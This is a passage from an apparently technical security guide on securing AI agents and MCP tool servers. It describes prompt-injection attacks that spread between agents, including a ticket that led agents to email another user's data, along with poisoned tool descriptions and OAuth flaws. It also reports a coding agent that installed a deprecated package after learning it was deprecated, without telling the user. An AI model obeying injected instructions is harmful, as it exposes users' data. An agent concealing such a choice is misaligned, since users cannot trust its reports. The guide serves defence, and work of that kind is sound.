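WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger controls, but not this one. Before connecting an agent to an older tool, a company should check whether the tool meets the current standard instead of assuming that it does.

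### How one agent passes an instruction to another

Many companies divide work among several agents, such as one that sorts support tickets, one that looks up customers and one that sends email. Each can have its own identity with narrow permissions, but an attacker who manipulates the ticket-sorting agent can sometimes use the others through it.

Costello demonstrated this on ServiceNow in earlier research. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, he filed a ticket containing an instruction to send him data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read it was supposed to do a simple task such as categorising tickets. Instead it called on one agent that could read records and another that could send email, and together the three agents completed the lethal trifecta.

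ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but it left the feature on by default. ServiceNow's answer has some logic, since the feature is meant to let agents cooperate. Costello would prefer it to be off until customers turn it on. That seems the better default, because many customers won't know that a ticket-sorting agent can reach the others. He also argues that only a human check would fix the problem, but a company could reduce the risk without one by preventing agents that read outsiders' text from calling agents that can send mail.

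In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported similar attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, the attacks start when one agent picks up a hostile instruction from content or a task and passes it to the next agent as ordinary work. The second agent trusts the request because it comes from inside the company, though it might have refused the same request from the attacker.

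Some of his attacks ended by making a server send requests to internal addresses that the attacker could not reach directly, a technique called server-side request forgery. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had such a flaw, rated 8 out of 10 for severity. Its web client followed redirects without properly checking whether they led to internal addresses. Google fixed it by allowing only approved address ranges and blocking unsafe addresses. The flaw in Rapid7's tool scored only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

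Mohiuddin calls this class of attack "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one communication system and exploits the trust built into another. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that it is essentially prompt injection. He seems right about the cause, but the new name draws attention to a practical problem. A company may filter messages from outsiders but let messages between its own agents through unchecked. Google's fix suggests that the name matters less than the controls at the receiving end, because a check on the destination address works whether the request came from a hostile web page, another agent or an honest mistake.

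Maloyan and Namiot (2026) attribute part of the problem to MCP itself. They identify three basic weaknesses in the specification, one of which is that trust spreads implicitly when a host uses several servers.

An attack can spread from one agent to another without a direct connection between them. *Agent-to-Agent Worm Propagation in MCP-Based AI Systems*, a poster by Yildirim and Kultekin at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes how. One agent reads a poisoned tool description and writes a message into a shared channel, such as Slack or Jira. Another agent later reads the channel as part of its normal work and may act on the message with its own tools. A reviewer should therefore treat two agents as connected if one can write where the other reads.

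Passing the original user's identity along the chain lets the last service check that person's rights, but this is not enough if the user has broad rights, as a support manager might. The company can also restrict what one agent may send to another. If the ticket agent can pass on only a ticket number and one of six categories, an attacker has almost no room to include an instruction.

### Checks before release

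The owner should go through these checks with someone who did not build the agent, and record the results in the inventory.

1. Disable the builder's account in a test environment. If the agent stops working, it still depends on her credentials.
2. Ask the same question from two accounts with different rights. The agent should not show the less privileged user anything she couldn't open herself.
3. Try to use the agent as someone else by giving that person's name or email address. The attempt should fail without a login.
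4. Search the production settings for default, shared and development credentials, and try any that turn up. None should work.
5. Try to reach the agent and each of its tools from outside the company's network. Block anything that has no reason to be public.
6. Request records in bulk. A limit should stop the requests, and an alert should reach a person who knows what to do with it.
7. Make a request that needs approval, then try to approve it through the channel that carried the request. The agent should not proceed.
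8. List every agent that can call this one, every agent it can call, and every channel they share. Remove the connections that nobody needs.
9. Put a harmless test instruction in the kind of text that outsiders can write, and check whether this agent or any other acts on it.
10. Find one test request in the log of each connected service. The entries should make it possible to identify both the agent and the person it acted for, or the scheduled job if there was no person.
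11. Revoke the agent's access and measure how long its calls continue to work. If the delay is too long, shorten the token lifetime or add a way to block the agent at the service.
12. Confirm who may use the agent, and set a date on which the owner must renew its access or retire it.

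## Controlling who can call a remote tool server

A well-chosen agent identity achieves little if the tool server accepts requests from anyone. Remote servers are the main concern because outsiders may be able to reach them. MCP has OAuth rules for servers that communicate over the web. Local servers that use standard input and output take their credentials from the machine's environment instead.

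### From the first refusal to an accepted token

Suppose the CRM tool server from the complaints example runs at `https://crm-tools.example.com`. The company's login service, at `https://login.example.com`, signs users in and issues tokens, which makes it the authorisation server in OAuth terms. The steps below follow Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and happen when the account manager's agent first connects.

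The agent's MCP client sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and gives the address of a metadata file:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://crm-tools.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="complaints:read"
```

The metadata file names the authorisation server. The client then fetches a second file from that server. This file lists the addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens, and includes the server's identifier, called the issuer. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client must reject the file if the issuer differs from the address it used for the lookup. Otherwise, an attacker's site could pass itself off as the company's login service.

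The `scope` value specifies which permissions the client should request. If it is missing, the client requests every scope listed in the server's metadata, so the owner should keep that list short.

Before anyone can sign in, the authorisation server has to know which application is asking and which callback address should receive the result. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives three ways to arrange this:

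- **Pre-registration:** an administrator enters the application's details in advance.
- **Client ID Metadata Document:** the application's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes a file with its name and permitted callback addresses. The authorisation server fetches the file and checks it.
- **Dynamic client registration:** an application registers itself by sending a request. MCP now discourages this but still allows it for older authorisation servers.

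Pre-registration is usually best for an internal server, because the company knows which hosts its staff use and can refuse all others. A public server can't know its clients in advance, so metadata documents suit it better. A metadata document shows that the client's developer controls a web domain. An attacker can own a domain too, so the owner of an authorisation server can limit it to documents from domains they trust.

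The client next prepares PKCE, the protection for the one-time code. It generates a long random secret, called the verifier, and computes a challenge from it:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so nobody who sees the challenge can work out the verifier. The client opens the account manager's browser at the login page and sends the challenge, the callback address, the scopes and, in the `resource` field, the tool server's address.

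The user signs in and sees a consent page with the application's name, the permissions it wants and where the authorisation result will go. If she agrees, the authorisation server sends her browser to the callback address with a one-time code. The client then sends the code and the verifier to the authorisation server, which repeats the calculation on the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge.

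Before the exchange, the client also compares the issuer named in the reply with the one it recorded at the start. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorisation server tricks the client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate server. PKCE does not protect against this because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

The token might contain these details:

```json
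{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "account-manager-17",
  "aud": "https://crm-tools.example.com",
  "scope": "complaints:read",
  "exp": 1793491200
}
```

The `aud` field, short for audience, identifies the only server that should accept the token. The client attaches the token to every request, and the tool server checks that it is genuine, has not expired and lists that server in `aud`. Without the audience check, a token that the same login service issued for a lunch-ordering application might also give access to the CRM.

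If the token is valid but lacks the scope for a tool, the server returns status code 403 and names the missing scope. The client can then ask the account manager for that permission. A token that starts with read access and gains more only when necessary is less useful to a thief.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that audience binding depends on the authorisation server. Clients must always send the `resource` field, but some authorisation servers may ignore it. The owner should therefore inspect a real token to check that it names the right server.

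### Why a tool server needs a separate token for the next service

Many tool servers have to call another service to do their work. MCP forbids them from forwarding the agent's token to that service, even though this would be the easiest approach to code.

A tool server can forward an agent's token to a second service only if one of the two accepts tokens meant for the other, which means skipping the audience check. Someone who steals a token from one service could then use it at the other. An agent could also send its token directly to the second service, bypassing any rate limits or filters in the tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding makes incidents harder to investigate, since the second service's log may not show that the request came through the tool server.

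The tool server should instead act as an OAuth client of the second service and obtain a separate token from that service's authorisation server. The tool server does not need to expose this token to the agent.

This arrangement can still make the tool server a confused deputy, even if no model misbehaves. Suppose a tool server connects agents to an outside project-tracking service. The tracking service treats the tool server as one application, however many agents use it. Alice approves the connection once, and her browser stores a cookie that records her approval.

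An attacker then uses dynamic registration to add his own client to the tool server, with a callback address on his website. He sends Alice a link that starts a login for that client. When her browser reaches the tracking service, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, because Alice has already approved the tool server. The tool server completes the login and sends a code to the attacker's website. He exchanges the code for a token that lets him use the tool server as Alice. PKCE does not stop him, because he started the login and has the verifier.

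To prevent this, the tool server must show its own consent page before it sends Alice to the tracking service. It must also record approval separately for each user and client, so that her approval of one agent does not cover the attacker's.

### How the rules changed from 2024 to 2026

| MCP version | Main changes to authentication |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authentication requirement for remote servers |
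| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; dynamic client registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for, and servers must check it |
| 25 November 2025 | Metadata documents become the preferred way to register; clients can ask for scopes step by step |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer in a login reply when it is present; dynamic registration deprecated |

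The first two rows come from Zhou and colleagues, who describe the March 2025 framework as mandatory for servers on the web. This does not mean that every server needs a login. The Model Context Protocol made authorisation optional in the June 2025 version, and it remains optional in the July 2026 version, so an owner can put a tool server on the internet with no login and still comply with the protocol.

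The June 2025 version made the largest practical difference. According to Model Context Protocol, it required clients to name the intended server, to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The latest version also requires clients to keep separate registration details for each authorisation server, according to Model Context Protocol's official changelog, *Key Changes* (2026). If a tool server switches to a new authorisation server, the client must register with the new one and must not send it the old credentials.

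The July 2026 version of MCP requires the audience check and bans forwarding tokens, but other protections remain recommendations. The claim in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) that this version turned lessons from audience and confused-deputy failures into non-negotiable requirements is therefore only partly true. For example, authorisation servers should include the issuer in a login reply, but they don't have to. If a server never includes it, the client continues without protection against mix-up attacks. A later version will probably make the issuer compulsory.

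MCP keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so dynamic registration should also remain in the protocol until at least July 2027.

The July 2026 version ended sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between requests now gives the client a handle, such as a basket number, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Developers therefore have to add a check that the handle belongs to the user named in the token. If the server treats the handle itself as proof of identity, anyone who guesses or steals it can access another user's work.

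The specification does not cover the design of the authorisation server. Owners decide how long tokens last, which client domains to trust and what each scope permits. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* argues that agent identity, authorisation of individual requests, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. Tigera sells security software, but its point is fair. In the complaints example, the `complaints:read` scope does not limit the account manager to her own region, so the CRM or its tool server must enforce that limit.

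An optional extension that matters to larger companies lets administrators approve trusted agents centrally, according to Auth0, which sells login software. Staff then don't have to judge each connection themselves.

### What went wrong on 119 OAuth servers

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported finding 7,973 live servers, 2,428 of which used OAuth. They tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each.

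The way the researchers chose the 119 servers affects what this result means. To avoid registering by hand with each server, they kept only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 that turned out not to require authentication and 7 that completed a login without any action from the user. They could not test another 573, including 316 behind strict company access controls.

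The final group therefore included only servers that advertised dynamic registration, the method that later proved most troublesome, and it left out many servers that companies had locked down. The result can't be used to estimate how common flaws are among the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise dynamic registration.

The researchers connected to each server through GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, recorded the login traffic and sent altered requests. They checked all 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325 flaws. Their counts by type add up to 335, so the total may be slightly off.

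| Flaw | Servers (of 119) | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any callback address | 114 | Codes sent to his own site, if a victim approves |
| PKCE is optional, or a weak version is accepted | 81 | Use of a code he has intercepted |
| Consent page does not show the callback address | 72 | Approval from a user who can't see where the code will go |
| Login accepts a changed callback address | 28 | Codes from a login that appears to be for a genuine client |
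| Login accepts an unregistered client | 12 | A consent page with misleading details about the client |
| PKCE protects the login to the tool server but not to the next service | 12 | A weaker point at which to steal a code |
| Return address travels in an unprotected field | 7 | Codes redirected to his own site |
| A code works more than once | 6 | Extra tokens from a used code |
| The value that ties a reply to its request is missing or predictable | 3 | A victim's session linked to a login he controls |

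Open registration, the most common flaw, leaves the consent page as almost the only protection. An attacker still needs a victim to follow a link and approve the request, but on 72 of the servers the consent page did not show where the authorization code would go. Some owners might not consider open registration a mistake, since dynamic registration exists to admit unknown applications, whose callback addresses the owner has never seen. Seven of the nine vulnerabilities for which the researchers obtained CVE numbers involved open registration. One was in a server that gives coding agents access to a company's error-monitoring data (CVE-2026-26390).

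Metadata documents would close much of this gap by listing the permitted callback addresses, but they do not fully protect desktop agents. Such an agent usually receives its authorisation code at a `localhost` address, a port on the user's own machine. The document can't prove which program is listening on that port, so a malicious program could impersonate a well-known agent. An authorisation server should show an extra warning when a client has only `localhost` callbacks.

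A server for managing database projects had a different flaw, which arose because it sent users to another login service. It put the final return address in a field that passed through the user's browser and did not check the field when it came back. An attacker could change the address so that the server sent him the victim's code. The researchers recommend keeping the return address on the server and sending only a random reference through the browser.

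In a third case, a document-management server accepted both a changed callback address and a login without PKCE (CVE-2025-69898). Zhou and colleagues attribute the account takeover to the combination, but requiring PKCE would probably not have been enough. PKCE protects against someone who intercepts a code from a login that another person started. An attacker who writes the login link can include a challenge made from his own verifier, so checking the callback address matters more here.

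The researchers did not take over real accounts. They stopped once they had confirmed each weakness and tested full attacks only in controlled environments.

### The exposed customer records

The most serious exposure that Zhou and colleagues describe needed none of these techniques. They examined a random sample of the 3,233 servers without authentication (40.55% of the total). Most were tests or demonstrations, but one was the internal CRM server with more than 5,000 customer records (CVE-2025-61510).

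A single request from outside the company's network would have shown that outsiders could reach the server without logging in. The missing login may have seemed harmless on a server meant for internal use. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many servers they selected, so we can't estimate how many of the other 3,232 open servers hold real data.

### Why 91.8% and 40.55% measure different things

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) calculated that 91.8% of 414 tested servers had no OAuth. This figure is easy to confuse with the much lower 40.55% of servers without authentication. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, code repositories and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 servers in four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026. Padilla then ran security tests on 414 of them and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities.

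A server without OAuth can still require a fixed token or key, so not all of the 91.8% were open to anyone. Some of the fixed tokens were predictable or empty, but Padilla does not say how many. Padilla later calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", which blurs this distinction. Padilla counted the servers whose tools needed no credential in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
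|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464, in one scan |
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |

The two studies give quite different answers even to the same question. The studies used different sources, and Padilla did not test servers that returned an authentication error to the first request. This would have excluded many servers that properly enforce a login, raising the share without OAuth. Zhou and colleagues kept those servers in the count, so their figures are the better guide to how common authentication is.

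In Padilla's scans, 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later, which supports the view that many exposed servers are short-lived demonstrations, tests or previews rather than permanent business systems. But only 9 of the 41 servers rated critical were gone, so the riskiest servers may last longer than the rest, although 41 is a small number.

A demonstration server can also be dangerous. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without requiring authentication. The count is based largely on the tools' names and descriptions, and one server can offer many such tools. But strangers who can run commands on even a test server could use any cloud credentials stored on it or reach other machines on its network.

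Most of the 68 vulnerabilities were unrelated to login. For example, one server passed search text to its database unsafely, and another would fetch any web address a caller supplied. Padilla concluded that the second server could reach the cloud provider's internal credential service, because a request to it took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it is weaker evidence that it succeeded. Requiring a login would not fix these flaws, but it would greatly reduce the number of people who could exploit them.

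Both studies collected their data before the July 2026 version of MCP came out, so they can't show whether the new rules have helped.

### Acceptance checks for a server owner

The owner should run these checks on a test copy of the server, with test accounts and a tool that can edit web requests. They are worth running even if the login service is a commercial product, because it may be configured to allow more than its defaults do. If the production server fails the first check and holds private data or can run commands, the owner should take it off the internet until it is fixed.

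| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| From outside the company's network, list the tools and call one without a token. Repeat this for every address and older connection method the server supports. | The server refuses every request and reveals no tool names. |
| Use an expired token, then a valid token that the same login service issued for another application. | The server refuses both with status code 401. |
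| With a read-only token, call a tool that changes a record. | The server refuses with status code 403, even if it had hidden the tool from the list. |
| Register a new client with a callback address on a domain nobody has approved. | The authorisation server refuses. On an internal server, open registration is off. |
| Start a login with an invented client ID. | The login stops before the consent page. |
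| Start a login for a genuine client, but alter its callback address slightly. | The login stops and sends nothing to the altered address. |
| Start a login without a PKCE challenge, then with the `plain` method, which sends the verifier itself as the challenge. | The authorisation server refuses both. |
| Redeem a code with the wrong verifier. Then redeem a valid code twice. | Only the first use of the valid code, with the right verifier, produces a token. |
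| Read the consent page as an ordinary user would. | It shows the client's name, the permissions and the callback address, with a warning for `localhost`. |
| Approve one client, then connect another from the same browser. | The user has to approve the new client separately. |
| If the server passes users to another login service, alter the value that travels through the browser. | The server rejects the reply. |
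| Compare the agent's token with the one the tool server sends to the next service. | They are different, and each names the service that receives it. |
| Sign in as one user and supply a handle that belongs to another. | The server refuses. |

The PKCE check has to test the authorisation server directly. MCP requires clients to stop if the server's metadata does not advertise PKCE, but an attacker can write a client that ignores this rule.

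The owner should repeat the checks after changing the login service, adding a client or updating the server's software. One callback address added for testing can undo several of these protections.

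## Choosing tool server software and controlling its updates

A login controls who can call a tool server, but not what the server's code does with those calls. Companies often use tool servers that somebody else wrote, and these servers handle the agent's data and usually hold a credential. A company therefore has to choose the software carefully and review it whenever it changes.

### Four ways a tool server can harm a working agent

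A vulnerable server contains an unintentional flaw that an attacker can exploit. Anthropic once published an example server that let an agent control a web browser using a program called Puppeteer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, a prompt injection can make that server start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The host allows the call under the developer's existing permission, even though the developer approved only web browsing.

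Suppose an agent asks a malicious mail server to send an invoice. The server sends it, but also sends a copy to the server's author. The agent gets a truthful confirmation that the invoice went out. The model has not followed any hostile instruction, so training it to resist prompt injection would not help.

A poisoned tool description can be dangerous even when the server's code is harmless. If a currency converter's description tells the model to read a password file before each conversion, the model may do so with a file tool from another, trustworthy server. The converter never has to run, because the model has already read its description. Instructions in a tool's output can influence the model in the same way, but a reviewer can't read outputs in advance.

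A server can also register a tool under the same name as another server's tool, so that the host sends calls to the wrong tool (Metere, 2026, *Attested Tool-Server Admission*). A host can prevent this by prefixing each tool's name with its server's name.

A server can change after a reviewer has approved it and develop any of these problems. Bishop Fox, a security company, gives the example of postmark-mcp, a package with a clean history that later became malicious. A local server changes through a new version of itself or of a package it depends on. The operator of a remote server can change it at any time without customers installing anything.

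Updating quickly protects against known vulnerabilities, but any update could also introduce a malicious change. A company has to weigh these two risks for each server it uses.

### What changed in the official registry

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the entire official MCP registry as of August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers. Each published version of a server has a record that can include a description, the packages to install and any remote address. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

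| Change between versions | Servers (of 8,900) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or remote address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | About 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

A silent change alters the description or the destination but keeps the identifiers the same. Even a spelling correction to a description counts, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description. The 40.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the software began to behave differently. Registry data can't be used to measure that, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A developer can rewrite every tool description, or add a tool that deletes files, without leaving a trace in the registry.

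Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves to another host were routine, such as a change of hosting company. But neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover by someone who has stolen the maintainer's account. An agent that looks up the server's name again will go to the new host, while one configured with the old address will keep calling the old host, which its owner may have abandoned.

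Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. Among servers with several versions, those with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. If one in ten of the stable servers had such a finding, that odds ratio would mean about one in four of the others did. Kraishan suggests that poorly run projects both change more and contain more weaknesses. Code size may also explain part of the link, because larger projects had more findings and the comparison did not adjust for size. A silent change is still a reason to inspect a server sooner, and it is easy to check for.

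Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and found that only 56% were real, and only 17% of those for command injection. Correcting for this reduces the share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper authentication, often because of a careless default setting. Raw counts from other studies may have similar errors. Li and Gao (2025), in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, studied six other registries and, by Kraishan's account, identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 entries. This lower rate may be due more to their scanner than to safer servers.

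The scan found no poisoned tool descriptions. Kraishan puts the upper limit at 0.03% of the 14,353 servers, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, which raises the limit to about 0.09%. The scanner's patterns could recognise only obvious instructions, so it may have missed disguised ones. Crude tool poisoning is evidently rare in this registry, but a company should still read the descriptions, because doing so takes little time and a single poisoned server can be enough to compromise an agent.

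Popularity is a poor guide when choosing a server, because the number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings. Popular servers did better than others of the same size and age, but they also tended to have more code. The connection method was a more useful sign. Of the 308 servers that declared SSE, a method MCP has deprecated, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement.

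### Who checks the marketplaces

Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* that OX Security, which sells security software, gathered 15,465 servers from three public registries, including the official one, and analysed their 5,095 unique hostnames. More than 2% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere, and some of those domains were for sale. Whoever bought one could set up a server at an address that agents may still call. That server would receive whatever the agents sent, including a fixed key if their configuration contained one.

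The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) adds that OX found no vetting by the marketplaces, and that some hosts ran through consumer tunnels, which give a program on someone's own computer a public web address. These tunnels are handy for demonstrations, but a company shouldn't send customer records through one.

OX also found that nearly 16% of the hostnames resolved to addresses outside the United States, including in Russia and China. Location matters to a company that has to keep data in a particular country. An address outside the United States does not make a server insecure, and a European company might prefer a European host.

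OX benefits if companies worry about MCP. In April 2026 it reported a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in MCP, which Anthropic dismissed as expected behaviour. The dead domains are stronger evidence because anyone can check a hostname. OX's server total is harder to interpret because it counted fewer servers in three registries than Kraishan found in the official one alone. The two must have counted differently or at different times.

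In a separate test, OX Security submitted a malicious server to 11 marketplaces. Nine accepted it, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Reviewers should not treat a marketplace listing as evidence that a server is safe unless the marketplace explains what it checks.

OX's report also describes a permissions test in which a malicious server asked Claude Code for a harmless file and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then asked for sensitive files, including `.env`, which often contains passwords, and got them without another prompt. Anthropic replied that "always allow" is documented to work this way, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. OX used an old model, Haiku 3.5, and a current one might have refused, but the permission setting would still have suppressed the prompt.

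### When a coding agent chooses the server

Sometimes a coding agent chooses the server, rather than anyone in the company. A developer tells the agent to set up a connection to GitHub, and it picks a package. In November 2026, Glow Labs, the research team of the security firm Glow, reported sessions in which the agent picked a package that its maintainers had abandoned.

The researchers read transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Because the researchers looked only at sessions involving deprecated servers, the study does not show how often agents choose them overall.

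GitHub maintains its own MCP server, but in one session the agent installed an old Anthropic example server instead. The maintainers had archived that project in May 2025, with a notice that it would get no more security updates. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in this group of old servers, including the one in the Puppeteer server, and the maintainers said they would not fix them. Help Net Security reports no known attacks.

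The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, since July 2025. The number of users must be much smaller, because one machine or automated job can download a package many times. Still, deprecation has not stopped people and programs from installing the packages.

Telling the agent to look up a package first is not a reliable fix. In one session the agent looked up the package, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. npm will not remove the deprecated packages either. An owner can withdraw a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and the old GitHub server had 185,239.

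Vulnerability scanners tend to miss these servers because the flaws have no CVE numbers and the servers never appear in a project's list of dependencies. A company can search its machines' configuration files for the old package names, using the inventory methods described earlier. It can prevent new installations with hooks, which many coding agents support. A hook is a small program that the host runs before an action, and it can block any server not on the company's approved list.

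### One release with 15 sets of dependencies

A company that has found a good server usually pins it by naming one exact version in the configuration. In November 2026, James Lagermann of the network-security company Corelight showed that a pinned server can still change, although Chi calls pinning "the entire fix" in *Pin your MCP server versions*.

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a community server run on an administrator's workstation. The configuration, which nobody edited, told the package runner `uvx` to start one fixed release of the server. Over five weeks, that release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the other packages it needs to work. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the libraries for encryption and login tokens and the MCP development kit.

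The pin covered only the server's own package. That package declared which others it needed, but not as a list of exact versions, so `uvx` chose them afresh from the public registry each time it rebuilt the server's environment. The difference looks like this, with an invented example:

```text
# Declared by the server's package
cryptography>=42

# Recorded in a lock file
cryptography==43.0.1 --hash=sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
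```

A declaration like the one at the top accepts any version from 42 upwards. A narrower range is safer but can still let in malicious code. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that attackers have published such code as patch releases, the smallest kind of update, which even a range such as `~1.2.3` accepts.

Package runners can download whatever the registry offers when a server starts. Obot's *MCP Server Supply Chain Security* warns that this happens at every start, which overstates the problem a little. Corelight's assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a cached copy. But the cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every couple of days, and each rebuild could have picked up a hijacked package. Such packages may be online for only minutes or hours. In June 2026, a self-spreading program infected MCP-themed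 packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python, and searched for the keys of AI coding assistants.

Corelight did not report malicious code in any of the 15 sets, but such code would have had a great deal of access. In one week, the tool servers on this workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

#### Freezing the dependencies

The community server's developers had supplied a lock file, but `uvx` did not use it. A lock file lists every package with its exact version and a hash, a short value calculated from the package's contents. If someone replaces a package with an altered one under the same version number, the hash no longer matches and the installer stops.

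Corelight pinned each of five tool servers to a specific commit (a recorded state of the source code), installed it once from a hash-checked lock file, turned off update checks and had the assistant start the installed program directly. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages always matched the list from installation day. This was a small test at one company, but we should expect this result because nothing is downloaded when a server starts.

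For Dana's file server, the change in Claude Desktop's configuration would look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "reports": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": [
        "C:\\mcp\\reports\\node_modules\\@modelcontextprotocol\\server-filesystem\\dist\\index.js",
        "C:\\Users\\dana\\Reports"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

An administrator first installs the package in `C:\mcp\reports` with `npm ci`, which installs the exact versions listed in the lock file. Dana's account should be able to read that folder but not change it.

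A container image can also keep the dependencies from changing, because it packs the server and everything it needs into one file. Chi's advice works here if the configuration identifies the image by its hash instead of a label such as "latest". Whoever builds the image still has to use a lock file, or the next build may contain different packages.

#### The cost in late security fixes

Freezing a server's software versions blocks fixes as well as malicious updates. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have chosen that day, and some of those packages were important for security. An older package isn't necessarily vulnerable, but if it is, the company stays exposed until somebody updates the lock file.

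A nightly check covers the servers Lagermann maintains for vulnerabilities, and he updates any affected server the next morning. If a fix appears on Monday, his servers run the flawed package for about a day. A team that reviews its lock files once a quarter could run it for three months, which might be worse than not freezing the server.

A security fix for a flaw that affects the server should get a quick review the same day. Routine updates can wait a week or so, by which time other people will probably have discovered any hijacked release.

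A company can also check which packages its servers run. Help Net Security's *Open-source MCP server monitoring for Python apps* (2026) describes a free sensor from the security company BlueRock that records the version and hash of every module a Python server loads. These hashes cover individual files, while a lock file's hashes cover whole packages, so the company needs to record the file hashes at installation for later comparison. The free version records changes but does not block them.

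Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at each start or at each installation or image build. The sample was not random, but it suggests that a company shouldn't assume the vendor's instructions produce a fixed installation.

### An approval procedure

The reviewer should treat a server from a public marketplace as untrusted until it has passed these steps.

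| Step | What to do | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Start from the service owner's website and follow its link to the package. Approve one server per service. | The name came only from a coding agent, or the project is archived or deprecated |
| Maintainer | Find out who can publish a release and how quickly they fixed past flaws. | Nobody answers security reports |
| Code and tool descriptions | Read the parts that run commands, open files or contact other addresses. Save the full list of tools and read every description. | A description tells the model to do something unrelated to the tool |
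| Permissions | Give the server its own narrow credential, and list the tools that the agent may call. | It needs an administrator's rights for an ordinary job |
| Fixed dependencies | Install from a hash-checked lock file or an image identified by its hash. | The server downloads code when it starts |
| Private registry | Store the approved files in the company's own registry, and have agents install only from there. | Machines can still install servers from public registries |
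| Review on change | Compare the code, lock file, tool list and remote host with the approved copies. | Anything differs and nobody has approved it |
| Removal | Delete the configuration entry and installed files, and revoke the credential. | A machine still has a copy |

A catalogue label showing who maintains a server can help with the second step. For example, Docker marks whether each server in its catalogue comes from a verified publisher or the community, and ties each local server to a specific commit. The commit identifies the code that Docker built, but the company adopting the server still has to decide whether it wants that code.

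The reviewer should fetch the tool list using the same account and scopes as the agent, since a server may show different tools to different callers, and save a copy. A program can then fetch the list at regular intervals and block the server if any tool's name, description or input has changed. The security company Trail of Bits has released a test version of mcp-context-protector, a wrapper that defends against prompt injection through tool descriptions.

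The comparison covers much less for a remote server. The company can check the host and the tool list, but the operator can change a tool's code without changing its description, and the company would see no sign of it. Approving a remote server therefore mostly means judging its operator, and the company should send the server only data it would trust the operator to hold.

A private registry can be a list of approved names, but it protects better if it also stores the files. Otherwise, agents still download from the public registry and may get something the reviewer never examined. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) describes a free product from Stacklok that lets an administrator curate a catalogue, sign servers and verify their origin. ToolHive also runs each server in a container, which limits the damage a bad one can do. Its access rules and audit logs work only after the company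 has connected it to its own login and monitoring systems, a task Help Net Security calls "a second project".

Taking a server out of the catalogue does not remove it from laptops, so the company also needs to search every machine for it. If the server was remote, the company should also block its old address at the proxy in case somebody else buys the domain.

### What signatures and attestation can prove

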